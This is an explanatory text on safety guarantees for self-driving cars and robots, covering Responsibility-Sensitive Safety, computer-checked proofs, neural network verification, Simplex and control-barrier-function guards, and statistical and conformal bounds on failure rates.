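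Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that when two cars that can see each other collide, at least one of them is always responsible. They admit that this can fail when something blocks the view. In their example, a yellow car follows a red one at a safe distance. The red car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary blue car, and the yellow car, which has no room to swerve, hits the blue one. The red car broke the rules but was not part of the collision, and the yellow car was entitled to assume that the red one was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead.

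The Mobileye researchers use the same kind of induction to prove that nobody crashes on roads with parallel lanes if everyone follows the rules, and they extend the proof to hidden road users. For junctions, they mostly assert that the argument carries over. On any real street some road users break the rules, so the theorem doesn't predict how many crashes there will be. It does show that the rules are consistent and complete enough to prevent crashes if followed, which has not been shown for most highway codes.

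The result about the car ahead is narrower, but it doesn't need everyone to obey. The driver in front may be drunk or asleep, provided that the car doesn't reverse or slow down faster than b_max. If it hits a concrete barrier and stops dead, the proof no longer applies. (Hasuo's example is a car hit by a comet.)

### Pedestrians

RSS treats pedestrians much like cars, but with different constants and a priority that depends on the road. On a residential street, the pedestrian has priority and might walk off in any direction. With a reaction time of half a second, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², someone standing still can cover 50 centimetres before stopping again, so the car must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of about 15 metres, although their stated constants give only about 5.

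At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car has priority and may drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out far enough ahead, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late and the car hits them, the car is not responsible. The car may also drive as if nobody will dash out from behind a parked van.

The delivery robot's maker had to add running children to the model and lower the robot's speed to keep its guarantee. Under RSS, a car could kill a child who ran out from behind a van without violating the guarantee, which is only that the car won't be to blame for a crash. Waymo's crash counts would include the death because they ignore fault. A manufacturer worried about liability has good reason to want the RSS guarantee, but a city that wants fewer deaths also needs the crash counts. There is still a case for limiting the guarantee in roughly this way.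 If the planner had to allow for a child behind every parked vehicle, cars would have to drive very slowly on most streets, which human drivers don't do either.

### What computers have checked

A mistake in a worked example, like the 15 metres, is harmless if someone notices it. Several groups have rewritten parts of RSS in a stricter form because a mistake in a proof may be harder to notice.

When Roohi and colleagues tried to do this for a straight road, they found problems in the rules. As they read them, a rear car that had stopped in a dangerous situation could never move forward again, and a front car that had stopped could drive off but never slow down afterwards. The definition of a safe distance also assumed that every car knows the others' speeds without delay. ρ covered the delay in responding to danger but not in noticing it, and they argued informally that cars could crash as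 a result. One plausible repair is to make ρ long enough to cover both delays. In the motorway example, an extra 0.2 seconds raises the safe distance from 111 to 123 metres. Roohi and colleagues were not sure how to fix the definitions and wanted a formal proof of any repair. None of the nine automatic verification tools they examined could express the problem.

Hasuo set out the logic of RSS more clearly but proved it by hand. His theorem covers two cars in one lane and, for simplicity, ignores their lengths. He also separates the safety rules from the five principles of responsibility, which earlier accounts had blurred together. The rules are mathematical, while the principles are in ordinary language, so his argument that a car obeying the rules also behaves responsibly is only informal. Each of the many driving scenarios needs its own rule and proof. Hasuo thinks the effort is worthwhile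 because a rule needs to be proved only once, and others can then use it for decades.

His group then developed a logic for writing such proofs. Each statement names a condition at the start of a manoeuvre, the manoeuvre, a condition at the end and something that stays true throughout, such as the absence of a collision. If one manoeuvre ends in the condition from which another can start, their proofs can be combined. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how the group used this to split pulling over into simpler parts and guarantee that the car also reaches its stopping place. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the method to junctions.

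In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked the proof by computer using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model, the controller reads the exact positions and speeds at least every ρ seconds. If the gap is safe, each car may choose any acceleration within its limits; otherwise, the rear car must brake. The proof covers every permitted choice, so it applies to any controller that stays within these limits.

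The central step is to find a statement that is true at the start and stays true each time the controller runs. Strauss and Mitsch used the statement illustrated by the motorway example, that if both cars began to brake now, the rear one gently and the front one hard, the rear one would stop behind the front one. Software can in principle settle the remaining algebra without help, but it would have taken too long, so they had to break the problem into smaller steps by hand.

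They also proved that d_min is the shortest safe distance, since with any smaller gap some permitted behaviour leads to a crash. They proved both results for two cars approaching each other in a single lane as well, where each has to brake. At 15 m/s each, with the same constants as before, those cars need 114 metres between them. The original rules require the car on the wrong side to brake harder, but Strauss and Mitsch gave both cars the same minimum braking rate.

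The proofs don't cover the rules for sideways motion, which are left to later work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can drift left and then right without a pause, so the proofs for forward and backward motion don't carry over directly. The proofs also leave out tyre friction, which would make the equations of motion much harder to reason about. The method turns a checked controller into Python code, but the proof for that step treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

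A monitor derived from the proof checks whether a real or simulated car behaves as the model assumes. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating when it should have started to brake. The monitor raised the alarm while braking would still have prevented the crash.

A computer-checked proof applies only to the formula that was entered into the computer. The distance formula printed in the article has ½ a where it should have ½ a ρ². The error makes no difference when the reaction time ρ is 1 second, but with a reaction time of 2 seconds and an acceleration of 3 m/s² it makes the gap 4.5 metres too short. The theorem would be false with the printed formula, so the version in the prover was presumably correct, and the proof wouldn't cover a car that used the printed one.

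More recent work has applied RSS and KeYmaera X to other driving systems. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) contains a checked proof that a car steered by a neural network keeps a minimum distance from another car in its lane, except from starting positions where a crash is unavoidable. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the RSS distances to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) covers the component of Autoware, an existing driving program, that keeps a vehicle on a planned series of points. It combines a KeYmaera X model of the component with checks made while the component runs.

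## How can a guarantee cover a machine run by a neural network?

The RSS rules fit on a page, and a proof can refer to them line by line. A neural network is a long calculation without such rules. During training, a computer tunes the network's thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are mostly right. Engineers can extend a guarantee to a machine run by such a network either by proving a property of the network's calculation or by leaving the network unproved and adding a runtime guard that overrides it in time.

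### Verifying the network

Most networks consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters and adds up the results. In the most common design, it passes the sum to the next layer if the sum is positive and passes zero otherwise. A test runs a single input through these layers, while a verifier runs a whole set of inputs through at once and calculates limits on the outputs that the set can produce.

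Suppose a tiny network sets the delivery robot's speed when a pedestrian is ahead. Its input x is the pedestrian's distance in metres to the right of the robot's path, with negative numbers for the left. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, and the other outputs −x when x is negative. Otherwise each outputs 0. The network adds the two outputs to get the speed in metres per second. The maker wants to prove that the robot never exceeds 1.5 m/s when the pedestrian is within a metre of its path, that is, for every x from −1 to 1.

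The simplest verifier tracks the smallest and largest value that each neuron can have. Here both neurons stay between 0 and 1, so the speed is between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property. The speed could reach 2 only if both neurons were at 1, which would require the pedestrian to be on both sides of the path at once.

A better verifier bounds each neuron with a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron is at most (1 + x)/2 and the second is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and shows that the speed is at most 1, which proves the property. If the lines are too loose, the verifier can split the set of inputs. The second neuron is always zero for x from 0 to 1, and the first is always zero for x from −1 to 0, so even the simplest method gives a limit of 1 in each half.

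Splitting can take very long because every neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases. The standard historical example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, so a single network could in principle have 2³⁰⁰ cases. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of turning advice. In 2017, researchers checked ten properties of these networks. One such property might be that the network never reports "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of these checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

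Proofs about neural networks are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Many took the winning tool about two seconds. It proved the property for 139 combinations and found a counterexample for each of the other 47, which is a specific situation where the network breaks the rule. Engineers can use a counterexample to repair the network, and random testing might never have found it.

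### What the latest tools can prove

The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems in all. The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. In the competition's main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. These are some of its results:

| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | Suitable turn advice over ranges of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 186 |
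| Image classifier, 138 million parameters | Same answer after small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Two small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | Same answer after every colour value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Simplified object detector, images of 52 × 52 pixels | The detector still finds the object after a small change to the image | 66 | 0 | 72 |
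| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same answer after small changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 45 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on the operations it contains as well as its size. The tool settled every problem for the largest network, an older image classifier, but left 77 unresolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than the classifier's. The competition's transformers were also deliberately shallow and narrow, and classified only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The models that now control general-purpose robots are transformers with billions of parameters.

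Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One competition network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in each colour value, classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, and for 66% of the pictures the tool could also prove that no change of that size would change the network's correct answer. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, classified 57% correctly, and the tool could produce the same kind of proof for 35%.

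A guarantee of this kind also requires the verifier itself to be correct. The competition's organisers judged one answer from the winning tool and 94 from the fourth-placed tool to be incorrect or unsupported. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems but gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The transformer problems are also a poor test of a verifier's correctness, because the people who set them had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at each step, so an output calculated to be just inside a limit can fall outside it when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

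### Recognising pedestrians

Most of the image problems in the table concern robustness. The verifier takes a picture with a known label and proves that the network gives the same label to every picture within a small distance of it. The delivery robot's maker could prove, for example, that the network still labels a certain camera image as a pedestrian after any slight change to its pixels.

This would not show that the camera recognises pedestrians, because robustness and recognition are different properties and a network can have either one without the other. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every picture is perfectly robust, since no change to the pixels alters its output. The best of the three traffic-sign networks recognised 96% of the German signs in its test set, yet the winning tool didn't prove any robustness properties for any of them.

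Robustness proofs also cover very little of the variation in the street. When a pedestrian turns round or puts on a dark coat, thousands of pixels change by large amounts, but the image still shows a pedestrian. One group of problems in the competition concerns whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. The winning tool proved 93 of these 100 problems, but the movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the delivery robot travels in five millionths of a second.

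Ideally, the maker would prove that the network recognises every picture of a pedestrian. That would require a mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels are pictures of pedestrians, and nobody knows how to write one, which is why developers use neural networks for this job. ACAS Xu avoids the problem because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, which make "straight ahead and approaching" easy to define. Its proofs assume that another part of the aircraft measured those numbers correctly.

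One attempt to get round this problem uses a second network to generate the images. In a set of competition problems, a generator produces road images with a car at a chosen distance, and another network has to estimate the distance from the image. The verifier can then check a whole range of distances and backgrounds. The winning tool proved the required property in 8 of these 21 problems and disproved it in 12. We learn more from such a proof than from a robustness proof, because the property is about a car at a distance and not about pixels. But the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover a car with a mattress on its roof if the generator never learned to draw one.

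Proving that a network is robust around a test photograph covers every slight variation of that photograph, which no amount of testing can do. But a maker who does this for 10,000 photographs still has evidence only about a sample. Whether those photographs resemble the pedestrians the machine will encounter next month is still an empirical question.

Network verification is most useful when the inputs are measured quantities and the property is easy to state, as in a controller that turns distances and speeds into steering. Even then, to prove something about a whole journey, engineers have to combine the limit on a single output with a model of how the machine moves, as in the KeYmaera X proof for a car steered by a neural network. A few competition problems include such a model, in networks trained to act as safety certificates, but these networks have at most six inputs describing the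 state and about 4,000 parameters.

### The Simplex architecture

A guard avoids the need to prove anything about the network. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches between two controllers. The advanced controller performs well but may be a black box. The backup controller is simple and designed primarily for safety.

For the delivery robot, the advanced controller would be a neural network, and the backup controller would only apply the brakes. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

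1. The network proposes a speed and a direction.
2. The decision module calculates how much room the robot would need to stop if it accepted the proposal.
3. If the nearest person is farther away than that, the robot carries out the proposal.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over and brakes.
5. The network gets control back once the nearest person is far enough away, with some distance to spare. Without this margin, the robot might switch back and forth many times a second.

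The second step needs a formula. Let v be the higher of the robot's present and proposed speeds. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second, the robot needs 0.2v + v²/4 metres and 0.2 + v/2 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking towards it at 2 m/s covers 0.4 + v metres. Together they cover v²/4 + 1.2v + 0.4 metres. At 2 m/s this gives the familiar 3.8 metres, and at 1 m/s it gives 1.85 metres.

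The proof is the same induction as for the safe following distance. The proof holds whatever the network proposes, because the robot carries out a proposal only if doing so leaves enough room to stop. Engineers have to verify the backup controller, the switching rule and the model of how the robot and people move, but not the network.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* applies this design to cars, with the RSS distance as the switching rule and RSS's proper response as the backup. It also nests one Simplex inside another. In its example, a car has to pull over and stop at a chosen place. The outer backup guarantees that the car gets there without a collision only if the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, an inner backup takes over with the ordinary RSS rule, which relies on a weaker assumption. The car may then miss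 its stopping place, but it still avoids a collision.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex either accepts the network's command or replaces it. For a robot that works close to people, this can cause a lot of sudden braking. A control barrier function lets the guard change a command only as much as safety requires.

The engineer chooses a function h that gives a number to every state x of the robot and its surroundings. The number is positive where the state is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it, so the safe set consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. The guard then allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

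> dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and can fall quickly. Near the edge it can fall only slowly, and at the edge, where h is zero, it cannot fall.

The robot stays in the safe set because the quantity h·e^(αt) never decreases. Its rate of change is e^(αt)·(dh/dt + αh), which the condition makes zero or more. After t seconds, h is therefore at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so if h starts positive, it stays positive.

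In practice, the guard is a small program. If the network's command satisfies the condition, the guard leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it looks for the closest command that satisfies the condition.

Suppose a robot is x metres from the edge of a safety zone around a person who is standing still. The engineer can take h = x. If the robot approaches at speed v, x falls by v metres every second, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αx. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 metres from the zone and up to 0.5 m/s when it is half a metre away. If it starts 2 metres away and always drives at the limit, it is 74 centimetres from the zone after one second and 10 centimetres after three, and it never enters.

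When the person walks towards the robot at speed w, the gap closes at v + w, and the condition becomes v ≤ αx − w. The table gives the robot's highest permitted speed with α = 1 per second.

| Distance to the safety zone | Person standing still | Person approaching at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 1 m/s | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | Must back away at 0.5 m/s |

A guard that didn't allow for the person's movement would let the robot drive at 2 m/s from 2 metres away, and the person would be inside the safety zone after 1.1 seconds. With the correct rule, the zone stays clear as long as the robot can back away fast enough. If a wall blocks its retreat, no command satisfies the condition, and the same can happen in an open space when someone runs at the robot. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, acknowledge this problem for their robot arm, which would have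 to exceed its own speed limits to avoid an obstacle that moves fast enough.

The constant α has to suit the machine, because a robot that drives at the limit αx has to slow down at the rate α²x. With α = 1 per second and x = 2 metres, that is 2 m/s every second, the most the delivery robot's brakes can do. With α = 2 per second, the robot could still be driving at 2 m/s a metre from the zone, but it would need brakes twice as strong. The simple version of the condition assumes that the machine carries out speed commands exactly, so the proof holds for a real robot only if its motors and brakes can keep up.

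### Guards on robots that follow spoken or written instructions

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" into robot movements. They are far too large for today's verifiers to check, and since 2025 several groups have put control barrier functions around them.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a guard called AEGIS and a set of simulated tests called SafeLIBERO. A robot arm has to carry out 16 household tasks with everyday objects placed either near the target or directly in the arm's way. Each task has two versions, each attempted 50 times, for 1,600 attempts in total. Without a guard, a leading model called π0.5 avoided hitting obstacles in 17% of its attempts. With AEGIS, that rose to 69%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 58% to 67.5%. The guard took about a third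 of a millisecond per step.

AEGIS comes with a theorem that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, but collisions occurred in 31% of the attempts. The theorem assumes that the guard has accurate information about the obstacle. In the tests, a vision-language model identified the one object in the scene most likely to get in the way. A second network located this object in the image, and two depth cameras supplied points on its surface. The software discarded the farthest 20% of these points as probable errors and enclosed the rest in an ellipsoid, which the gripper had to avoid.

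Any of these steps can break the theorem's assumption. The model may name the wrong object, or the detector may put it in the wrong place. Discarding a fifth of the points may also leave the ellipsoid too small to contain the whole obstacle, so it isn't a sound overapproximation. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to such errors. In the rest, other parts of the arm hit things, because the theorem covers only the gripper.

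Wilkinson and colleagues built a guard, VLPSA, that protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. Without needing to identify the obstacles, it divides the space around the arm into small cells, marks the occupied ones and calculates a function h that is zero on every surface and positive in the free space between them. They ran it on SafeLIBERO alongside a version of AEGIS. Their rules for what counts as a collision or a success differed somewhat from those in the earlier tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

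| Share of 1,600 attempts | No guard | AEGIS | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Task completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Task completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

The arm had a third as many collisions with VLPSA as with AEGIS, but it also completed fewer tasks. In about four fifths of the extra tasks it completed with AEGIS, the arm hit something on the way. It finished tasks without a collision about equally often with either guard.

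These results come from unusually favourable conditions. The simulator supplied images and distances without noise, and the researchers supplied the true identity of the obstacles, which AEGIS would have had to get from a vision-language model. VLPSA still had collisions in 8.8% of the attempts. Some involved obstacles that no camera could see. In others, an object slipped in the gripper and no longer occupied the space that the guard was protecting. Others came from how the simulator handles contact.

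Both groups also tried their guards on real arms, but neither paper gives collision rates for those trials. Wilkinson and colleagues had an arm put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace. The arm completed the task twice in one continuous trial, and h stayed positive throughout. This was an advance, because an earlier guard, in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), had handled moving obstacles only in simulation. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras supplied the map of occupied space. A neural network located the banana and the bowl, and the software deleted them from the map so that the guard would let the arm touch them. If the network mistook a hand for the banana, the software would delete the hand from the map too, and the guard would no longer protect it.

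### Trusting the guard instead of the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the general case for guards in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They note that the traditional way to make a critical system safe is to keep faults out of it. When failures must be extremely rare, this requires both testing and a nearly complete understanding of how each critical part works. Nobody has that understanding of a neural network, whose behaviour emerged from training. They therefore think keeping faults out of AI components is infeasible, and they call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

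Their alternative is to assume that the AI will sometimes fail and to catch the failure before it does harm. Simpler components monitor the AI and take over when necessary, backed by further layers of protection. The whole system can then be very safe even if little is known about the AI inside it. Engineers already treat bought-in software of uncertain quality this way. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to make the AI itself reliable through careful training and examination.

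The approach is attractive because it makes a very low failure rate more practical to confirm. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the delivery robot's network proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails to stop one dangerous proposal in 10,000. The robot then does something dangerous once in 10 million hours. By the 3/n rule, confirming this rate by driving would take 30 million hours without a failure. Confirming the guard's failure rate takes 30,000 staged emergencies without a failure, which a maker could manage. But the staged emergencies have to resemble the real ones, so if the network makes its mistakes mainly in fog, the maker must test the guard in fog.

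Fog matters because the guard also has to perceive the street. A guard for a chemical tank can read a pressure gauge, but Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard for a self-driving car can hardly identify other road users without machine learning. The guard then depends on the same kind of component it was supposed to make harmless. They conclude that such systems need both perspectives and look for ways to trust the learned perception as little as possible. These include using different kinds of sensors and software side by side, asking for explanations that another component can check, and dividing the operational design domain into very small domains. A guard that uses AI could also have a simpler guard of its own, and so on down to one that engineers have built and verified conventionally.

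How well this works depends on whether the last guard can do its job without recognising objects. The delivery robot's guard can, because a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest solid object and the robot can stop for a lamp post as readily as for a person, though some stops will be unnecessary. A car on a motorway can't brake hard for every drifting plastic bag without risking a collision from behind, so its guard has to tell a bag from a child. No conventional component can do that reliably. Using several sensors helps only as far as their failures are independent.

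Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that many accidents happen even though every component works as intended, because the components interact in unexpected ways. In a mild example, AEGIS steered the arm around an obstacle and sometimes left it at a height that was rare in the network's training data. This distribution shift could make the network behave erratically and fail to finish the task. In the longest tasks, the success rate fell from 54% to 46%.

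### Too restrictive or too loose?

Critics can object that a guard will stop the machine from doing anything useful if it accounts for everything that might happen, and that nobody can prove it is safe if it accounts for less.

The first problem occurs in both RSS and the VLPSA tests. With cautious settings, RSS requires a gap of 111 metres on a motorway. In the VLPSA tests, 39% of attempts with the guard ended with neither a collision nor a completed task, compared with 5% without it. Typically, the model kept reaching for something the guard blocked it from touching, when it needed a new plan. In the tasks that varied the object to be picked up, the guard reduced the completion rate from 49.5% to 39%.

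The overall results don't fit the dilemma, though. Both guards increased the number of completed tasks, because knocking things over often ruins the task. The share of attempts completed without a collision roughly tripled, partly because the tests put obstacles in the way of a model that had never learned to avoid them. On a robot that rarely hits anything, a guard has fewer failures to prevent, so the disruption from its interventions will matter more.

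If a guard is stricter than its assumptions require, better calculation can make it more permissive without making it less safe. The delivery robot's original guard braked whenever anyone came within 4 metres, so on a busy pavement the robot would hardly move. The formula for the Simplex guard rests on the same assumptions and lets the robot drive at 1 m/s until someone is within 1.85 metres. Wilkinson and colleagues removed similar unnecessary strictness from their map. If the cells are 3 centimetres wide, the guard treats many narrow gaps as blocked. With 1-centimetre cells everywhere, each update takes a quarter of a second, too slow for moving obstacles. They therefore use fine cells only around the task and coarse ones elsewhere, and let the arm enter any space that either map shows to be free. An update then takes less than a hundredth of a second.

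The dilemma is real when the guard is strict because people's movements are hard to predict. Suppose pedestrians regularly pass the delivery robot at a distance of 1.5 metres. If the guard must allow for any of them turning and walking straight at the robot, the formula limits the robot to about 0.8 m/s. If the guard could assume that nobody will step towards the robot, the limit would be its full 2 m/s. Most pedestrians never step towards it, so the strict rule cuts its speed by more than half to guard against something rare. Improving the calculation will not change this. The maker can either accept the lower speed or use a network to predict which pedestrians will turn, which makes the guarantee depend on those predictions.

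The same thing happened with the banana. A guard that treats every object as an obstacle doesn't need a neural network to recognize objects, but it also prevents the arm from picking anything up. To let the arm pick up the target, the guard has to identify it, and the researchers used a neural network for that.

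## What guarantees are possible short of certainty?

Nobody can prove that a guard will never fail if it depends on a neural network to tell a banana from a hand, but its maker may be able to show that it fails rarely. The table lists the possible guarantees from strongest to weakest, and most of its figures for the delivery robot are invented.

| Guarantee | Example for the delivery robot | Verifier level |
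|---|---|---|
| Proof for all modelled cases | It never touches a person while moving, if the assumptions about people, brakes and sensors hold | 9 or 10 |
| Sound upper bound on the probability of harm | At most one collision in 10 million hours, calculated from limits on how often each part fails | 9 or 10 |
| Statistical bound at a stated confidence | Less than one collision in 3,300 hours, with 95% confidence | None; closest to 8 |
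| Estimate that converges with more computation | One collision in 50,000 hours so far, in a simulation that would reach the right figure for its simulated streets if it ran for ever | 6 or 7 |
| Test score | It passes 490 of 500 standard tests | 1 to 5 |

The last column uses Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for grading verifiers. Level 0 means no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough tests, from improvised ones to automated tools that use the system's internals to search for inputs that might make it fail. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a limited time. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a proof that the probability is zero also counts. Level 10 is the same, but with a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Dalrymple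 and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. They consider level 9 enough for a formal proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that no human could read.

The difference between levels 6 and 8 matters when testing has to stop before it is complete. Suppose the maker divides the robot's possible situations into 100 million combinations of distance, speed and angle, and simulates them one by one. At level 6, the maker knows only that every combination will come up eventually. At level 8, the maker can stop after a day and know that 60 million have passed and 40 million remain. This count doesn't give the probability of harm, since the remaining 40 million may include situations the robot meets every day.

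Statistical bounds, such as the 3/n bound from failure-free driving, have no separate level. Like level 8, they give a definite figure after a limited amount of work, but an unlucky sample can make it wrong.

The ranking orders guarantees by kind, regardless of the failure rate each allows. A sound bound of one collision in 100 hours ranks above a statistical bound of one in 3,300 hours, but a city would be foolish to prefer it.

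### Proving that failures are rare

He and colleagues consider it impractical to prove that a self-driving car or household robot is safe in every scenario. They propose proving that its average failure rate is below a threshold, and then lowering the threshold as the machine improves. They call this provable probabilistic safety. The quantity to limit is the residual risk:

> residual risk = E[f(x)], the average of f(x) over all scenarios x, each weighted by its probability P(x)

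Here a scenario x is a whole sequence of events, such as one delivery, and f(x) is 1 if the machine fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. The maker has to prove that the residual risk is below a threshold θ.

Suppose the delivery robot fails in only two kinds of scenario. A child runs at it on a steep slope in one delivery in 2 million, and someone is lying on a dark pavement in one delivery in 5 million. The residual risk is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 failures per million deliveries. If θ is one in a million, the robot passes, even though it hits the person on the pavement every time. It could not be proved safe in every scenario.

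Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, had already argued for statistical guarantees on similar grounds. Engineers can sometimes hope that conventional software has no faults, but failures of neural networks are too easy to find for that hope to be realistic. Their measure is nearly the same sum, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use. They also point out that some errors remain however well developers train a network. If people disagree about whether a blurred shape at dusk is a person, no classifier can match all of them. Better data, for example from a second sensor, can reduce this kind of error, but more training on the same images can't.

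He and colleagues take their example thresholds from other studies. For self-driving cars they give a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half the respondents in a survey would accept. They don't state a period, but if the figure is per person per year, it allows five crashes a year in a city of 10 million. For aircraft the threshold is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and for robots that handle objects it is 10⁻⁴ per item. A robot that picks up 500 items an hour could fail once every 20 hours and still meet that threshold. That may be fine if a failure is a dropped parcel, but not if it is a crushed hand, so a threshold means little until someone has defined f.

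Their roadmap combines proof with statistics. The maker first identifies a set of scenarios, Ω, in which formal methods can prove that the machine never fails. Outside Ω, the maker simulates a sample of scenarios and has to show that

> failure rate in simulation + sampling error + machine error + surroundings error < θ

The sampling error comes from the limited number of simulated runs. The machine error comes from differences between the real robot and the simulated one, such as worn brakes, and the surroundings error comes from differences between real and simulated streets. If the four terms are 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 failures per million deliveries, they add up to 0.8, so the robot meets a threshold of one per million.

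He and colleagues suggest techniques to reduce the sampling error, including accelerated simulation and extreme value theory, which estimates the crash rate from near misses. Researchers measure the time between two road users passing through the same spot, then extrapolate from the smallest gaps to estimate how often the gap would be zero, meaning a collision. He and colleagues warn that the mathematical assumptions behind this extrapolation often don't hold.

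Proving part of the problem also saves a lot of sampling. By the 3/n rule, limiting the failure rate to one in 10 million takes 30 million simulated deliveries without a failure. If the proven region Ω contains 99% of deliveries, 300,000 from the other 1% are enough. However, according to He and colleagues' derivation, only the sampling error shrinks. The other two errors stay the same because they depend only on scenarios in which the machine fails, and Ω contains none.

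The surroundings error is the hardest to limit, because it depends on where the probabilities P(x) come from. He and colleagues would learn them from recorded data, using generative AI that produces realistic new scenarios. They think this would suit complicated surroundings better than a hand-written world model, which must include so much to cover every rare case that the resulting bound means little. For things the machine barely affects, such as the weather, they would take the probabilities from the recordings. Where people react to the machine, they would assume the worst behaviour that is reasonable given the law and expert knowledge.

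But a small mistake about how often a rare scenario occurs can add more risk than the threshold allows. If children run at the robot on steep slopes four times as often as the recordings suggest, the residual risk is higher by 1.5 failures per million deliveries, while θ is only one per million. To rule out such a mistake, the maker has to know how often dangerous scenarios occur to within less than one per million deliveries, which takes millions of recorded deliveries or another source of knowledge. Recording is still better than road testing, because street cameras can record children without putting a robot near them, and the recordings remain useful when the robot's software changes.

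He and colleagues rate their approach as reliable as a proof covering every scenario and almost as feasible as testing in simulation. The reliability claim will be true only when someone can put a trustworthy limit on the surroundings error. They acknowledge that this is hard and suggest research directions. They also accept that the maker has to repeat the proof after every software update, and they know of no effective solution to this in use.

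### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to attach a statistical guarantee to any predictor, including a neural network that nobody understands. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a calibration step that takes only a few lines of code. Suppose a network in the delivery robot predicts where a pedestrian will be one second from now. The maker calibrates it like this:

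1. Record 999 pedestrians who were not in the training data, and measure how far each one ends up from the predicted position.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, such as 1%, and multiply 999 + 1 by 99%, which gives 990. Take the 990th smallest error, say 60 centimetres.
4. For each new pedestrian, draw a circle with a radius of 60 centimetres around the predicted position, and keep the robot out of it.

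By the coverage theorem, the next pedestrian has at least a 99% chance of being inside the circle. If nothing sets this pedestrian apart from the other 999, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when all the errors are ordered by size. It therefore has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being among the 990 smallest, which would put the pedestrian inside the circle. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but its larger errors make the circle larger.

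The method is attractive because it can make a guard less restrictive. The robot's original proof allows for people walking at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, so after one second they could be anywhere within 2 metres of where they started. A 60-centimetre circle leaves the robot far more room.

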